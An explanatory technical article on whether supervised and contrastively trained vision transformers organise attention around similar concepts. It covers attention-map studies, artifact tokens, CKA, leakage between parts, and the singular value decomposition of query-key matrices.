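# Whether supervised and contrastively trained vision transformers organise attention around similar concepts

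## How attention works in a vision transformer, and how the training objectives differ

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It represents each patch as a vector, and its central operation, attention, updates each vector with information from the others. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) and trained it to predict class labels. Within a year, other groups were training nearly the same network without class labels. One way to do this is contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar vectors to things that belong together (two crops of one photograph, or a photograph and its caption) and dissimilar vectors to things that don't.

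Supervised and contrastive training both leave the formula for attention unchanged and alter only the weights inside it. The resulting models might therefore use attention to relate the same concepts, or they might use it for rather different things. A concept here is a visual property that a person can name, such as a colour, an object part or an object.

### From patches to tokens

Research in this area often uses ViT-B/16, the "Base" network with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) uses it to compare six training methods. The network divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch's token. The network then adds a position embedding, a vector that depends only on the patch's location. Without position embeddings, attention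 could not take the arrangement of the patches into account. In the original ViT, these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours.

The sequence also includes a class token (CLS), which does not represent any part of the image. It gathers information from the whole sequence, and in the original supervised ViT, the classifier uses only this token's final state.

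The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step and then a feedforward step, and both add their result to the tokens instead of replacing them:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x'))$$

Here LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before the step uses it, and MLP is the feedforward network. The running sum is called the residual stream. Since the feedforward step processes each token separately, only attention moves information between patches.

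### The two halves of an attention head

Each layer of ViT-B runs 12 attention computations in parallel, the attention heads, and each head has its own weights. Write $x_i$ for the normalised token $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, each with $d_h = 768/12 = 64$ numbers. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

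$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

and the vector that the head adds to token $i$ is

$$o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the attention score. The softmax, the fraction in the first formula, turns the scores of one query into positive weights that sum to one. These weights form the attention map of token $i$ in that head. With 12 layers, 12 heads and 197 tokens, Walmer and colleagues count more than 28,000 maps per image, so any study of attention has to summarise them.

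Putting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas splits the head into two parts with no weights in common:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

The query-key matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and the value-output matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from them. Both matrices are 768 by 768, but each is a product of two matrices with an inner dimension of 64, so its rank is at most 64.

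Applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys leaves every dot product unchanged, so a single row of $W_Q$ has no fixed meaning, but the product of the query and key matrices does. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, therefore use singular value decomposition to break this product, the query-key matrix, into pairs of directions. They leave out the bias vectors that some implementations add to queries and keys. A key bias doesn't affect attention, because it shifts all scores of one query equally and the softmax cancels the shift. A query bias $b_Q$ can affect it, because it adds a term $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$ that raises or lowers the score of token $j$ by the same amount for every query. The query-key matrix doesn't include this term, so the analysis could miss a head's general preference for certain tokens.

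For the copying half, *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) offers a useful picture. It treats an attention layer as a memory, in which the value weights detect patterns in the tokens and the attention weights scale each match. (The value weights thus play the part of "keys" in that paper, which can confuse.)

In an image of a car, a token on one wheel may give most of its attention weight to tokens on the other wheel. The query-key matrix determines this weighting. The value-output matrix determines what information the first token then receives, which could be the other wheel's colour, its position in the image, or the fact that it is a wheel.

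### The training objectives

Most of the losses below are cross-entropies, $-\sum_c t_c \log p_c$, where $t$ is a target distribution and $p$ is the predicted one. For a given target, the loss is smallest when $p$ matches $t$. The losses differ in where the target comes from and in what the alternatives $c$ are.

**Class labels.** In supervised training, the model assigns a probability to each class. The target puts all its probability on the correct label $y$, so the loss is $-\log p_y$. The usual datasets are ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and its superset ImageNet-21k, with 14 million images in 21,000 classes. DeiT is a family of supervised models whose distilled versions also learn from the predictions of a separate teacher network.

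**Two views of one image.** MoCo v3 is the contrastive method of Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. It takes two randomly distorted crops of each image and encodes one with the network under training, giving a vector $q$, and the other with a slowly moving average of that network, giving $k^+$. (These are vectors for whole images and have nothing to do with the queries and keys inside a head.) Crops of other images in the batch supply the negatives $k^-_1, k^-_2, \dots$ Write $s_+ = q \cdot k^+$ for the similarity of the matching pair and $s_j = q \cdot k^-_j$ for the similarity to negative $j$. The loss, InfoNCE, is then

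$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near misses from distant ones. With the default batch of 4,096 images, each crop has one right answer and 4,095 wrong ones.

**Images and captions.** Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, apply the same idea to 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Their model, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder. For a batch of $N$ pairs it computes all $N \times N$ cosine similarities $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and text $j$, and the loss asks for the true pairs in both directions:

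$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \left[\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Its objective rewards features that help tell one caption from another, while MoCo v3's rewards features that survive cropping and distortion. CLIP's only image augmentation is a random square crop, so its training does not penalise a representation for keeping colour, for example. The two contrastive models might therefore learn different concepts, but this is a guess until someone examines their representations.

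**Self-distillation.** DINO, the method of Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, has a student network and a teacher network of the same architecture. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Each network turns an image into a probability distribution over $K$ output dimensions, to which nobody has assigned a meaning, and the student learns to match the teacher on a different view of the same image:

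$$L = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} P_{\text{teacher}}(x)_c \, \log P_{\text{student}}(x')_c$$

The teacher receives only large crops, typically more than half of the image, while the student also receives small ones, so the student must often match the teacher's output for a large crop using only a small part of the image. Training can collapse, with both networks giving the same output for every image and the loss falling without any learning. MoCo v3 uses negatives to prevent this. DINO subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs, which stops any one dimension from dominating, and applies a low temperature, which stops the distribution from flattening out.

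*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) keeps this loss and adds two terms. The first trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. The second, KoLeo, spreads out the image vectors in a batch by penalising small distances between each vector and its nearest neighbour. In the paper's ablations, the masking term raised a segmentation score from 44.2 to 47.1, and KoLeo raised an image-retrieval score from 55.6 to 63.9.

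**Masked reconstruction.** Masked autoencoders (MAE) and SimMIM hide part of the image too, but the target is the missing pixels:

$$L = \sum_{i \in \text{hidden}} d(\hat{x}_i, x_i)$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the predicted patch, $x_i$ the true one and $d$ a measure of pixel error. No term compares one image with another or one view with another. These models are neither supervised nor contrastive, which makes them a helpful comparison: a feature of attention that they share with both other groups probably owes little to labels or to contrast.

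The losses also apply to different tokens. In the supervised ViT, MoCo v3 and DINO, the loss is computed from the class token alone, so a patch token affects it only through the information that attention eventually carries to the class token. DINOv2 and the reconstruction methods also set targets for individual patches. Attention must then carry information to hidden patches as well, because they can get their content only from other tokens.

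### Why DINO often counts as contrastive

Walmer and colleagues class both DINO and MoCo v3 as "contrastive" self-supervision, though they call their categories loose. Their description of contrastive learning mentions distractor views of other images, which DINO does not use. Pan and colleagues also group DINO with SimMIM and I-JEPA as having "either contrastive or mask prediction loss". Grouping DINO with contrastive methods is understandable, because DINO and MoCo v3 both compare two distorted views of an image, use a moving-average copy of the network, and train on ImageNet without its labels. Caron and colleagues note that DINO has the same overall structure as earlier self-supervised methods.

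They also state that DINO has no contrastive loss, and two later reviews agree. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) classes DINO as self-distillation rather than contrastive learning, and *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) calls it "non-contrastive". The formulas support this. In InfoNCE, the denominator sums over other images, so the loss falls when the network distinguishes an image from the others. In DINO's softmax, the denominator sums over output dimensions for the same image, which looks more like classification with classes that the teacher defines during training. Other images do affect DINO's training through the running mean, and KoLeo in DINOv2 pushes images apart quite directly, but neither method marks particular images as wrong answers for a given view.

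The stricter usage, which reserves "contrastive" for MoCo v3 and CLIP and "self-distillation" for DINO and DINOv2, changes how to read the literature. For example, Walmer and colleagues count CLIP as explicitly supervised because its captions come from people. In the stricter terms, their results about "contrastive" models cover one contrastive and one self-distilled model, while their results about "explicitly supervised" models include CLIP, which is contrastive.

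### The checkpoints behind the comparisons

Hardly anyone trains these networks afresh in order to compare them. Researchers download public checkpoints, and those differ in more than the objective.

| Model | Objective | Training data | Patch size (pixels) | Registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | Class labels | Commonly ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 16 | None |
| DeiT | Class labels, in some versions also a teacher's predictions | ImageNet-1k | 16 | None |
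| CLIP | Image-text contrast | 400 million image-text pairs | 32, 16 or 14 | None |
| MoCo v3 | Contrast between two views | ImageNet-1k without labels | 16 in the usual ViT-B | None |
| DINO | Self-distillation | ImageNet-1k without labels | 16 or 8 | None |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation with masked patches | LVD-142M, 142 million selected images | 14 | None at first, 4 in a later version |

Registers are extra learned tokens that belong to no patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) proposed them in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* after finding that about 2% of the tokens in a large DINOv2 model had a norm roughly ten times that of the rest. These outliers were mostly on uniform background and held little information about their own patch but a good deal about the whole image. The network was apparently using spare patches to store that information. Similar outliers appeared in DeiT-III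 (a later supervised recipe) and in OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), but not in DINO. Once the network had registers, the outliers disappeared. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses DINOv2 checkpoints in three sizes, each with four registers. Registers matter for a study of attention because the weights in an attention map sum to one, so any weight on a register leaves less for the patches.

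DINOv2 also differs from the other models in other ways. Its developers chose training images similar to those in existing curated collections, including ImageNet, and distilled the smaller models from one with 1.1 billion parameters. Its patch size of 14 gives 256 patch tokens for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 196 at size 16. The models' architectures also differ slightly. MoCo v3 uses fixed sine and cosine position embeddings, whereas the original ViT learns them, and CLIP has an additional layer normalisation before the first layer.

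In principle, the fairest comparison of supervised and contrastive training would be between DeiT without a teacher and MoCo v3, since both train on ImageNet-1k with the same patch size. Much of the detailed work compares other pairs. For example, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a supervised ViT-B/16 to DINOv2-B/14 with registers. Unequal training data alone could cause some of the differences between such models.

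### Three readings of the question

The question of whether the two kinds of model organise attention around similar concepts has at least three meanings, and the answer may be yes for one and no for another.

Organising attention around similar concepts can mean that attention lands on the same regions. To check this, it is enough to give both models the same image and compare their attention maps with each other or with an outline of the object. However, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* points out that a map shows where the weight falls but not whether position or content put it there. A token on a dog's leg may give weight to the dog's head because both are furry, because the head looks like a head, or because the head is up and to the left, and all three cases could produce the same map.

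A stricter question is whether attention links the same pairs of features in both models. For example, if an attention head in the supervised model matches leg-like queries with head-like keys, an attention head in the contrastive model might do the same. The evidence is in the query-key matrices, but subtracting one model's matrix from the other's would not reveal it, because training gives each network its own coordinates for the residual stream. A direction that responds to fur in one model need not do so in the other. Any comparison therefore has to use something the models share, such as their responses to the same images.

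The remaining interpretation concerns what heads pass on, which depends on the value-output matrix. Two heads could attend to the same patches for the same reason and still pass on different information, such as texture in one model and object identity in the other. Some of the work closest to this interpretation does not examine heads. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, compare CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT through networks of learned concepts, but they extract those concepts with a model that imitates the feedforward steps, so their results bear on attention only indirectly.

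Under each reading, models can be compared by summary statistics or by matching their concepts one to one. A statistic might be the share of attention that stays within an object, or the share of the query-key interaction that depends on content. Two models can have the same value for such a statistic even if one relates wheels to windows and the other relates wheels to road. Matching means finding a counterpart in one model for a concept, or pair of concepts, in the other, and showing that the two respond to the same images. This is much more work, and most published comparisons use only summary statistics.

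## Where attention lands in supervised and contrastive models

The simplest way to compare models is to give them the same images and check which patches receive the most attention weight. In 2022, Walmer and colleagues did this for six ViT-B/16 models: a supervised one, CLIP, MoCo v3, DINO, MAE and BEiT. Like MAE, BEiT is a reconstruction method, but it predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of the pixels. It also has no separate decoder, so its last layers have to do the reconstruction. Later work has changed the interpretation of the study's most striking result. Like the other studies of attention maps, the study compares summary statistics and doesn't match concepts between models.

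### Attention maps and object masks

Walmer and colleagues averaged the class token's attention maps over 5,000 images, 100 from each of 50 ImageNet classes, separately for each head and layer. In the middle and late layers, the averages fall into three groups. Those for MoCo v3 and DINO are blobs in the centre of the frame. Those for MAE and BEiT are more varied, probably because these models have to reconstruct every region. In the supervised model and CLIP, a few scattered patches receive strong weight, and the same patches recur across heads and layers, which the paper calls "Sparse Repeating Patterns". These patches differ from one image to the next and have no obvious connection to the object.

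Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a head that follows the object and a head that always attends to the middle would produce much the same average attention map. Maps for single images help to tell the two apart, and in MoCo v3 and DINO these tend to follow the object.

To put a number on this, Walmer and colleagues turned each class-token map into a mask by keeping the patches that hold 60% of the attention weight. They then compared the mask $M$ with a hand-drawn outline of the object $G$, using intersection over union:

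$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

The outlines came from PartImageNet, a dataset with labelled object parts, and results on a second dataset, COCO, were very similar. In all six models the score levels off around layers 3 to 6. It then drops in the supervised model and CLIP, at the depth where the sparse patterns begin, while attention in MoCo v3 and DINO stays aligned with the object. The score is for the best head in each layer, so a high value means only that at least one of the twelve heads picks out the object.

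On this measure, supervised and contrastive models agree fairly well in the early-to-middle layers. In the later layers, one contrastive model (CLIP) behaves like the supervised model and the other (MoCo v3) behaves like DINO, so the models don't divide into supervised and contrastive groups.

### What heads do at each depth

Patch tokens need a different kind of average, because each has its own location. Walmer and colleagues centred each patch's attention map on the patch itself before averaging. Some heads attend almost entirely to the patch itself, others to a soft neighbourhood around it, and others to a strip along its row or column. All the models also have heads that attend to a spot at a fixed offset, such as the patch just above. Walmer and colleagues call these offset local attention heads and think ViTs need them, because attention to a symmetrical neighbourhood can show that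 two features are close together but not which is on top. Offset heads typically occur only in the first 3 to 6 layers of the supervised, contrastive and DINO models, but they also occur deeper in MAE and BEiT.

The study's other measure is average attention distance. With $p_i$ as the position of patch $i$ on a grid scaled to a 1 by 1 square, and $N$ patches, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert .$$

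All six models have many long-range heads in their first layers, and their average attention distance dips around layers 3 to 6. It then rises in the supervised model, CLIP, MoCo v3 and DINO, whose last layers contain only long-range heads. MAE and BEiT keep a mixture of short-range and long-range heads to the end. In a wider set of 20 models, changes in network size and patch size had little effect on this ordering.

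Attention distance is similar in supervised and contrastive models and different in reconstruction models, but late-layer attention maps differ among the contrastive models. Neither measure identifies a concept, and a head that attends to patches at a fixed offset can do so using position alone.

### Similar features, and what CKA measures

Maps may differ while the resulting features agree. Walmer and colleagues tested this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of vectors for the same images even if the models use different coordinates. Let $X$ hold one model's vectors, one row per image, and $Y$ the other's, with the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

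$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F} = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top \rangle}{\lVert XX^\top \rVert_F\, \lVert YY^\top \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The second form is easier to interpret. $XX^\top$ is a table of how similar each image is to every other image according to the first model, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. Walmer and colleagues used a version that works in batches and leaves out each image's similarity to itself.

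The paper's text ranks the results without giving values. In the last layer, the class tokens of MoCo v3 and DINO are very similar, and those of the supervised model and CLIP are also relatively similar to both. MAE's class token is as similar to those of MoCo v3 and DINO as it is to BEiT's, although MAE is trained with no loss on its class token.

The patch tokens of MoCo v3, DINO and MAE, by contrast, are similar to one another, while those of the supervised model and CLIP have little in common. Walmer and colleagues suggest that supervision through the class token alone leaves the final patch tokens less consistent. That can't be the full explanation, because the losses of MoCo v3 and DINO also reach the patch tokens only through the class token.

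High CKA does not show that two models share concepts. One reason is that a few strong directions can dominate it. Let $\lambda_a$ and $u_a$ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of $XX^\top$, and $\mu_b$ and $w_b$ those of $YY^\top$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} \lambda_a\, \mu_b\, (u_a^\top w_b)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_a \lambda_a^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b \mu_b^2}}$$

so each pair of directions counts in proportion to the product of its eigenvalues. Suppose that each model has one direction of strength 10, which they share, and twenty of strength 1, which are unrelated across the models. CKA is then $100/(100+20) \approx 0.83$, although twenty of the twenty-one directions have no counterpart.

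CKA also depends on the choice of images. If two models both separate the 50 classes, their similarity tables will have the same 50 blocks, even if one model recognises a dog by its fur and the other by its outline. Only a CKA of exactly 1 would guarantee that every linear feature of one model has an equivalent in the other. With any lower value, concepts still have to be matched one to one. CKA on output tokens also does not show how attention helped to produce them.

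Walmer and colleagues' performance tests, which involve no further training, also show that models' attention maps and features do not always follow the same pattern. The first column below is the accuracy of classifying ImageNet images by their nearest neighbours. The second is the share of labelled points on an object, such as a particular wheel, that a model correctly locates in another image of the same kind of object. The third is a score for how well a model carries an object's outline from the first frame of a video to later ones.

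| Model | Classification (%) | Matching points (%) | Video outline (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.79 | 28.56 | 0.59 (8) |
| CLIP | 75.75 | 30.70 | 0.60 (9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.59 | 25.85 | 0.61 (11) |
| DINO | 76.06 | 28.28 | 0.60 (12) |
| MAE | 45.19 | 22.74 | 0.54 (12) |
| BEiT | 26.84 | 24.11 | 0.58 (9) |

The supervised model has the best classification score, helped by its training on ImageNet's labels, even though its late-layer attention maps are among the least object-like. On the video task, which relies on patch tokens, MoCo v3 and DINO peak near the end, while the supervised model and CLIP do best at layers 8 and 9 and then get worse, so their patch tokens seem to change in the last few layers.

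### Artifact tokens

Walmer and colleagues guessed that these late layers have finished with the layout of the scene and are preparing the final decision. A more likely explanation came a year later, when Darcet and colleagues reported high-norm outlier tokens, often called artifacts, and proposed registers in response. Like the sparse patterns, these tokens appear in supervised and CLIP-type models but not in DINO. Walmer and colleagues studied attention weights and not token norms, so attributing the patterns to these tokens is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

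*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) compares attention maps averaged over the ImageNet-1k validation set, using public checkpoints of DeiT III, CLIP, and DINOv2 with and without registers. Artifacts appeared in every model except DINOv2 with registers, which had clearer maps. The comparison is visual, and the checkpoints differ in more than their objective. However, DINOv2 without registers trains on neither labels nor captions and still has the artifacts, so they can't be a sign of explicit supervision.

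Artifacts distort attention maps by taking weight away from the other patches. Suppose an object covers 49 of 196 patches, and a head spreads 40% of its weight evenly over the object and puts the other 60% on four artifacts in the background. A mask that keeps 60% of the weight then consists of the four artifacts, and its IoU with the object is zero. If we remove the artifacts and rescale the remaining weights, the mask covers 30 of the 49 object patches and the IoU is 0.61, although the head's pattern over the object hasn't changed. Layer normalisation rescales every token before the head computes its key, so the artifacts must receive their weight because of the direction of their vectors rather than their large norm.

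Artifacts also make a patch's location an unreliable indicator of the information its token carries. A head that attends to an artifact in a patch of sky may be retrieving a summary of the whole image and no information about the sky.

The late split in Walmer and colleagues' maps is therefore poor evidence about concepts, as a result in their appendix already suggested. CLIP with 32-pixel patches, which has a quarter as many patches as the 16-pixel version, was much less affected by the sparse patterns. Its late maps resembled the centred blobs of MoCo v3 and DINO and overlapped much better with objects. The maps thus differed between CLIP models trained with the same objective. Walmer and colleagues suspected that the models with smaller patches had overfitted.

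Nozawa and colleagues also showed that training can change where a network attends with little effect on its classification accuracy. They trained large DINOv2 models with registers from scratch on ImageNet-1k, with and without two extra losses. The first loss selects the heads with the most attention inside a random box in the image, and trains the student's output from those heads to match the teacher's output for the box alone. The second does the same for the area outside the box. The averaged attention maps of most heads concentrate near the centre in the plain model, whereas different heads favour different positions in the model trained with both losses. A segmentation score computed from the attention maps rose from 63.67 to 67.29, while nearest-neighbour classification accuracy fell from 81.7% to 80.3%. Nozawa and colleagues add that the heads of plain DINOv2 already specialise in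 different content within an image, even though their averaged maps look similar.

### Why contrast and reconstruction lead to different maps

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, analysed theoretically how the contrastive and reconstruction objectives shape attention in a much simplified ViT with one layer and one head. They fixed the value matrix to the identity and started the query-key matrix at zero, so every patch at first attends equally to all the others. Each artificial image belongs to one of several clusters, and each cluster divides the image into areas whose patches share a feature. One area, the "global" one, has far more patches than any of the "local" ones, roughly as an animal's body may fill more of a photograph than a few leaves behind it.

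In masked reconstruction, the model can fill in a hidden patch only by copying its feature from visible patches in the same area. Huang and colleagues prove that training leads each hidden patch to direct nearly all its attention to visible patches in its own area, whether that area is large or small, so patches in different areas attend to different places. When the global area is dominant enough, this happens in two steps for patches in local areas. Their attention to the global area first decreases, and then their attention to their own area increases.

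The contrastive model averages the outputs of all patches into one vector per image, and two masked views of an image should get similar vectors. Let $a_{p \to i}$ be the total weight that patch $p$ gives to the visible patches of area $i$ in one view, and $a'_{p' \to i}$ the same for patch $p'$ in the other view. Up to scaling, the similarity of the two views is

$$\frac{1}{P^2} \sum_{p,\,p'} \sum_i a_{p \to i}\; a'_{p' \to i}$$

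for $P$ patches. If all patches in both views divide their attention in the same proportions $a_i$, this is just $\sum_i a_i^2$, which is largest when all the attention goes to a single area. Nothing in the sum rewards a patch for attending to its own area.

The starting point determines which area ends up with most of the attention. Suppose 98 of 196 patches are global and seven local areas have 14 patches each. Under equal attention, the global area receives 1/2 of the attention and each local area 1/14, so their contributions to the sum are 1/4 and 1/196. Leaving masking and negatives aside, raising the global area's attention score increases the similarity, while raising a local area's score decreases it. Huang and colleagues prove for their full model that all patches end up directing nearly all their attention to the global area, even when it is only moderately dominant.

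The theorems don't cover class labels, and in their contrastive model, queries depend only on a patch's position and keys only on a patch's content. A head in this model can learn that every position should attend to fur, but not that wheels should attend to other wheels. The theory therefore explains why attention might converge on one region, but doesn't address whether patches attend to things like themselves. Pan and colleagues measured that separately on images with an odd one out.

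For supervised training, the only evidence is a measurement by Huang and colleagues. They point out that average attention distance doesn't show whether different patches attend to one shared region or to many distant ones. They instead recorded the coordinates of the ten patches each query weighted most and computed how much these lists differed between queries. They did this for the 12 heads in the last layer of four ViT-B/16 models, using 152 images. MAE's attention was the most diverse, while that of MoCo v3, DINO and the supervised DeiT was more uniform. DeiT and MoCo v3, which are close to the fairest pair for comparison, are therefore both in the more uniform group. However, artifacts could produce the same score, because the lists agree just as well when all queries attend to the same few artifacts as when they all attend to the object.

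### Does the attended patch hold the attended concept?

The main objection to attention maps, which applies even to models without artifacts, is that where a head attends doesn't reliably show what information it uses. Beyond the first layer, a patch token also contains information that earlier attention layers have added from elsewhere. A head that attends to a bird's beak in layer 11 may be using information about the colour of the bird's legs.

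Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested how far this goes within a single object. (Metonymy is the figure of speech in which one thing stands for another that is related to it, as "the crown" does for a monarch.) They used photographs of birds (the CUB dataset) and faces (CelebA), whose labels describe attributes of particular parts, such as wing colour or whether a person is smiling. An existing part-discovery method divided each object into parts. For each part they trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes of all parts from that part's features alone. Their measure, part specificity, is

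$$\mathrm{PS}_g = \overline{\mathrm{mAP}}_g(\text{matching parts}) - \overline{\mathrm{mAP}}_g(\text{other parts})$$

averaged over the parts $g$. Here mAP is mean average precision, a score for how well the classifier predicts the attributes of part $g$, and the bars are averages over the discovered parts. If the wing's features are hardly better than the head's at predicting the wing's attributes, part specificity is close to zero.

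A low value could simply mean that birds with blue heads often have blue wings, so Aniraj and colleagues computed it in two ways. In "late masking", the model processes the whole image, and each part's features are the average of its final patch tokens. In "early masking", they block attention between parts in every layer, so no information can leak between them. The difference between the two values estimates how much information leaks when attention isn't blocked.

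| Model | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

(DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2.) Aniraj and colleagues put the increase from early masking at around threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but the figures above range from 1.2 to 3.7 times for birds and from about 4 to 15 times for faces. The effect on faces is large in every model, while for birds much of the low specificity seems to come from real correlations between parts, especially in MAE. Early masking also improved results in a test of RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The region that best predicted a disease overlapped with the radiologists' markings in 62% of cases with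 early masking, compared with 53% with late masking.

Late masking averages patch tokens, whereas early masking gives each part its own copy of the class token, so differences between the two conditions may reflect how the features are read out as well as what can leak. The test found leakage in one contrastive model, CLIP, at levels broadly like those of the DINO family. It didn't include MoCo v3 or a ViT trained on class labels, so it can't show whether supervised models leak more or less.

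However, leaked information may add to a token's local information without replacing it. Walmer and colleagues' point-matching test supports this. For each labelled point in one image, they found the most similar patch token in another image and counted it as correct if it lay within a tenth of the image's longer side from the true match. The six models were correct 23% to 31% of the time, compared with 1.3% for random features. If tokens described only the object as a whole, any patch on the object would match about equally well and the models should score lower, although position information in the tokens may also help. The best layers for this test were 8 to 11, whereas Aniraj and colleagues took their features from the end of the network, so leakage may also increase with depth. An attended patch's token probably holds some information about its own part of the image, but an attention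 map alone can't show whether the head uses that information.

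## Extracting pairs of attention directions from the query and key weights

A head's query and key weights contain the rule that produces its attention maps, and they stay the same for every image. Pan and colleagues break this rule into pairs of directions in token space. A token with a strong component along the first direction of a pair attends to tokens with a strong component along the second. The method needs no training or labels, and its algebra is exact, but it is less certain that the directions correspond to concepts.

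### From one score to a sum over modes

With the bias terms left out, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

This expression is bilinear, so doubling either token doubles the score. If both tokens are sums of features, the score is the sum of the scores for every pair of features, one from each token. The query-key matrix $M$ doesn't have to be symmetric, so a head can make fish tokens attend to person tokens without the reverse.

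Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

$$M = \sum_n \sigma_n\, u_n v_n^\top .$$

The $u_n$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_n$. The singular values $\sigma_n$ are positive and run from largest to smallest. Putting this into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_n (x_i \cdot u_n)\; \sigma_n\; (v_n \cdot x_j).$$

Each term is the contribution of one singular mode. It is the product of the attending token's component along the query direction $u_n$, the mode's strength, and the attended token's component along the key direction $v_n$, so it is zero if either component is zero. The query-key matrix of a head in ViT-B has rank at most 64, so each head has at most 64 modes and the whole network has at most 9,216.

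Take an invented head in a space with three orthonormal features: fish, person and grass. Let its matrix be 3 times fish-to-person plus 1 times grass-to-grass. This is already a singular value decomposition, with singular values 3 and 1. A patch on a fish lying in the grass might have the token $(2, 0, 1)$, listing the features in that order, and a patch on the angler might have the token $(0, 1, 2)$. The score that the fish patch gives to the angler patch is

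$$3 \times 2 \times 1 \;+\; 1 \times 1 \times 2 = 8 ,$$

with 6 from the fish-to-person mode and 2 from the grass mode. If the angler patch is the one attending, the score falls to 2, because the matrix has no link from people to fish.

A score of 8 means little by itself, because the softmax depends only on differences between the scores for one query. Suppose the only other patch is pure grass, with the token $(0, 0, 3)$. Its score with the fish patch as query is 3, all from the grass mode. The angler patch therefore scores 5 higher. The fish-to-person mode contributes 6 to this difference and the grass mode contributes $-1$, because it adds 2 to the angler patch's score but 3 to the grass patch's. By the same reasoning, even a mode with a very large singular value has no effect on attention if all tokens have the same component along its key direction.

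### Why the modes survive a change of basis

It would be simpler to skip the decomposition and interpret the coordinates of the queries and keys one at a time. However, those coordinates are arbitrary, and by more than a rotation. For any invertible matrix $A$ of the head's dimension, we can replace $W_Q$ with $A^\top W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $A^{-1} W_K$, and the product stays the same:

$$(A^\top W_Q)^\top (A^{-1} W_K) = W_Q^\top A A^{-1} W_K = M .$$

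*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives this as a short lemma. $A$ can stretch and shear the coordinates as well as rotate them.

The invented head shows what goes wrong. Let it have two dimensions, with the fish-to-person link in the first coordinate and the grass link in the second. The fish patch then has the query $(6, 1)$ and the angler patch has the key $(1, 2)$, and their dot product is 8. Now apply

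$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query becomes $(6, 7)$ and the key becomes $(-1, 2)$, but their dot product is still 8, and all other scores also stay the same. However, the first key coordinate now responds to "person minus grass", and the second query coordinate responds to a mixture of fish and grass. Someone reading the coordinates would report rules that exist only because of the choice of $A$. The singular modes depend only on $M$, so they are still fish-to-person and grass-to-grass.

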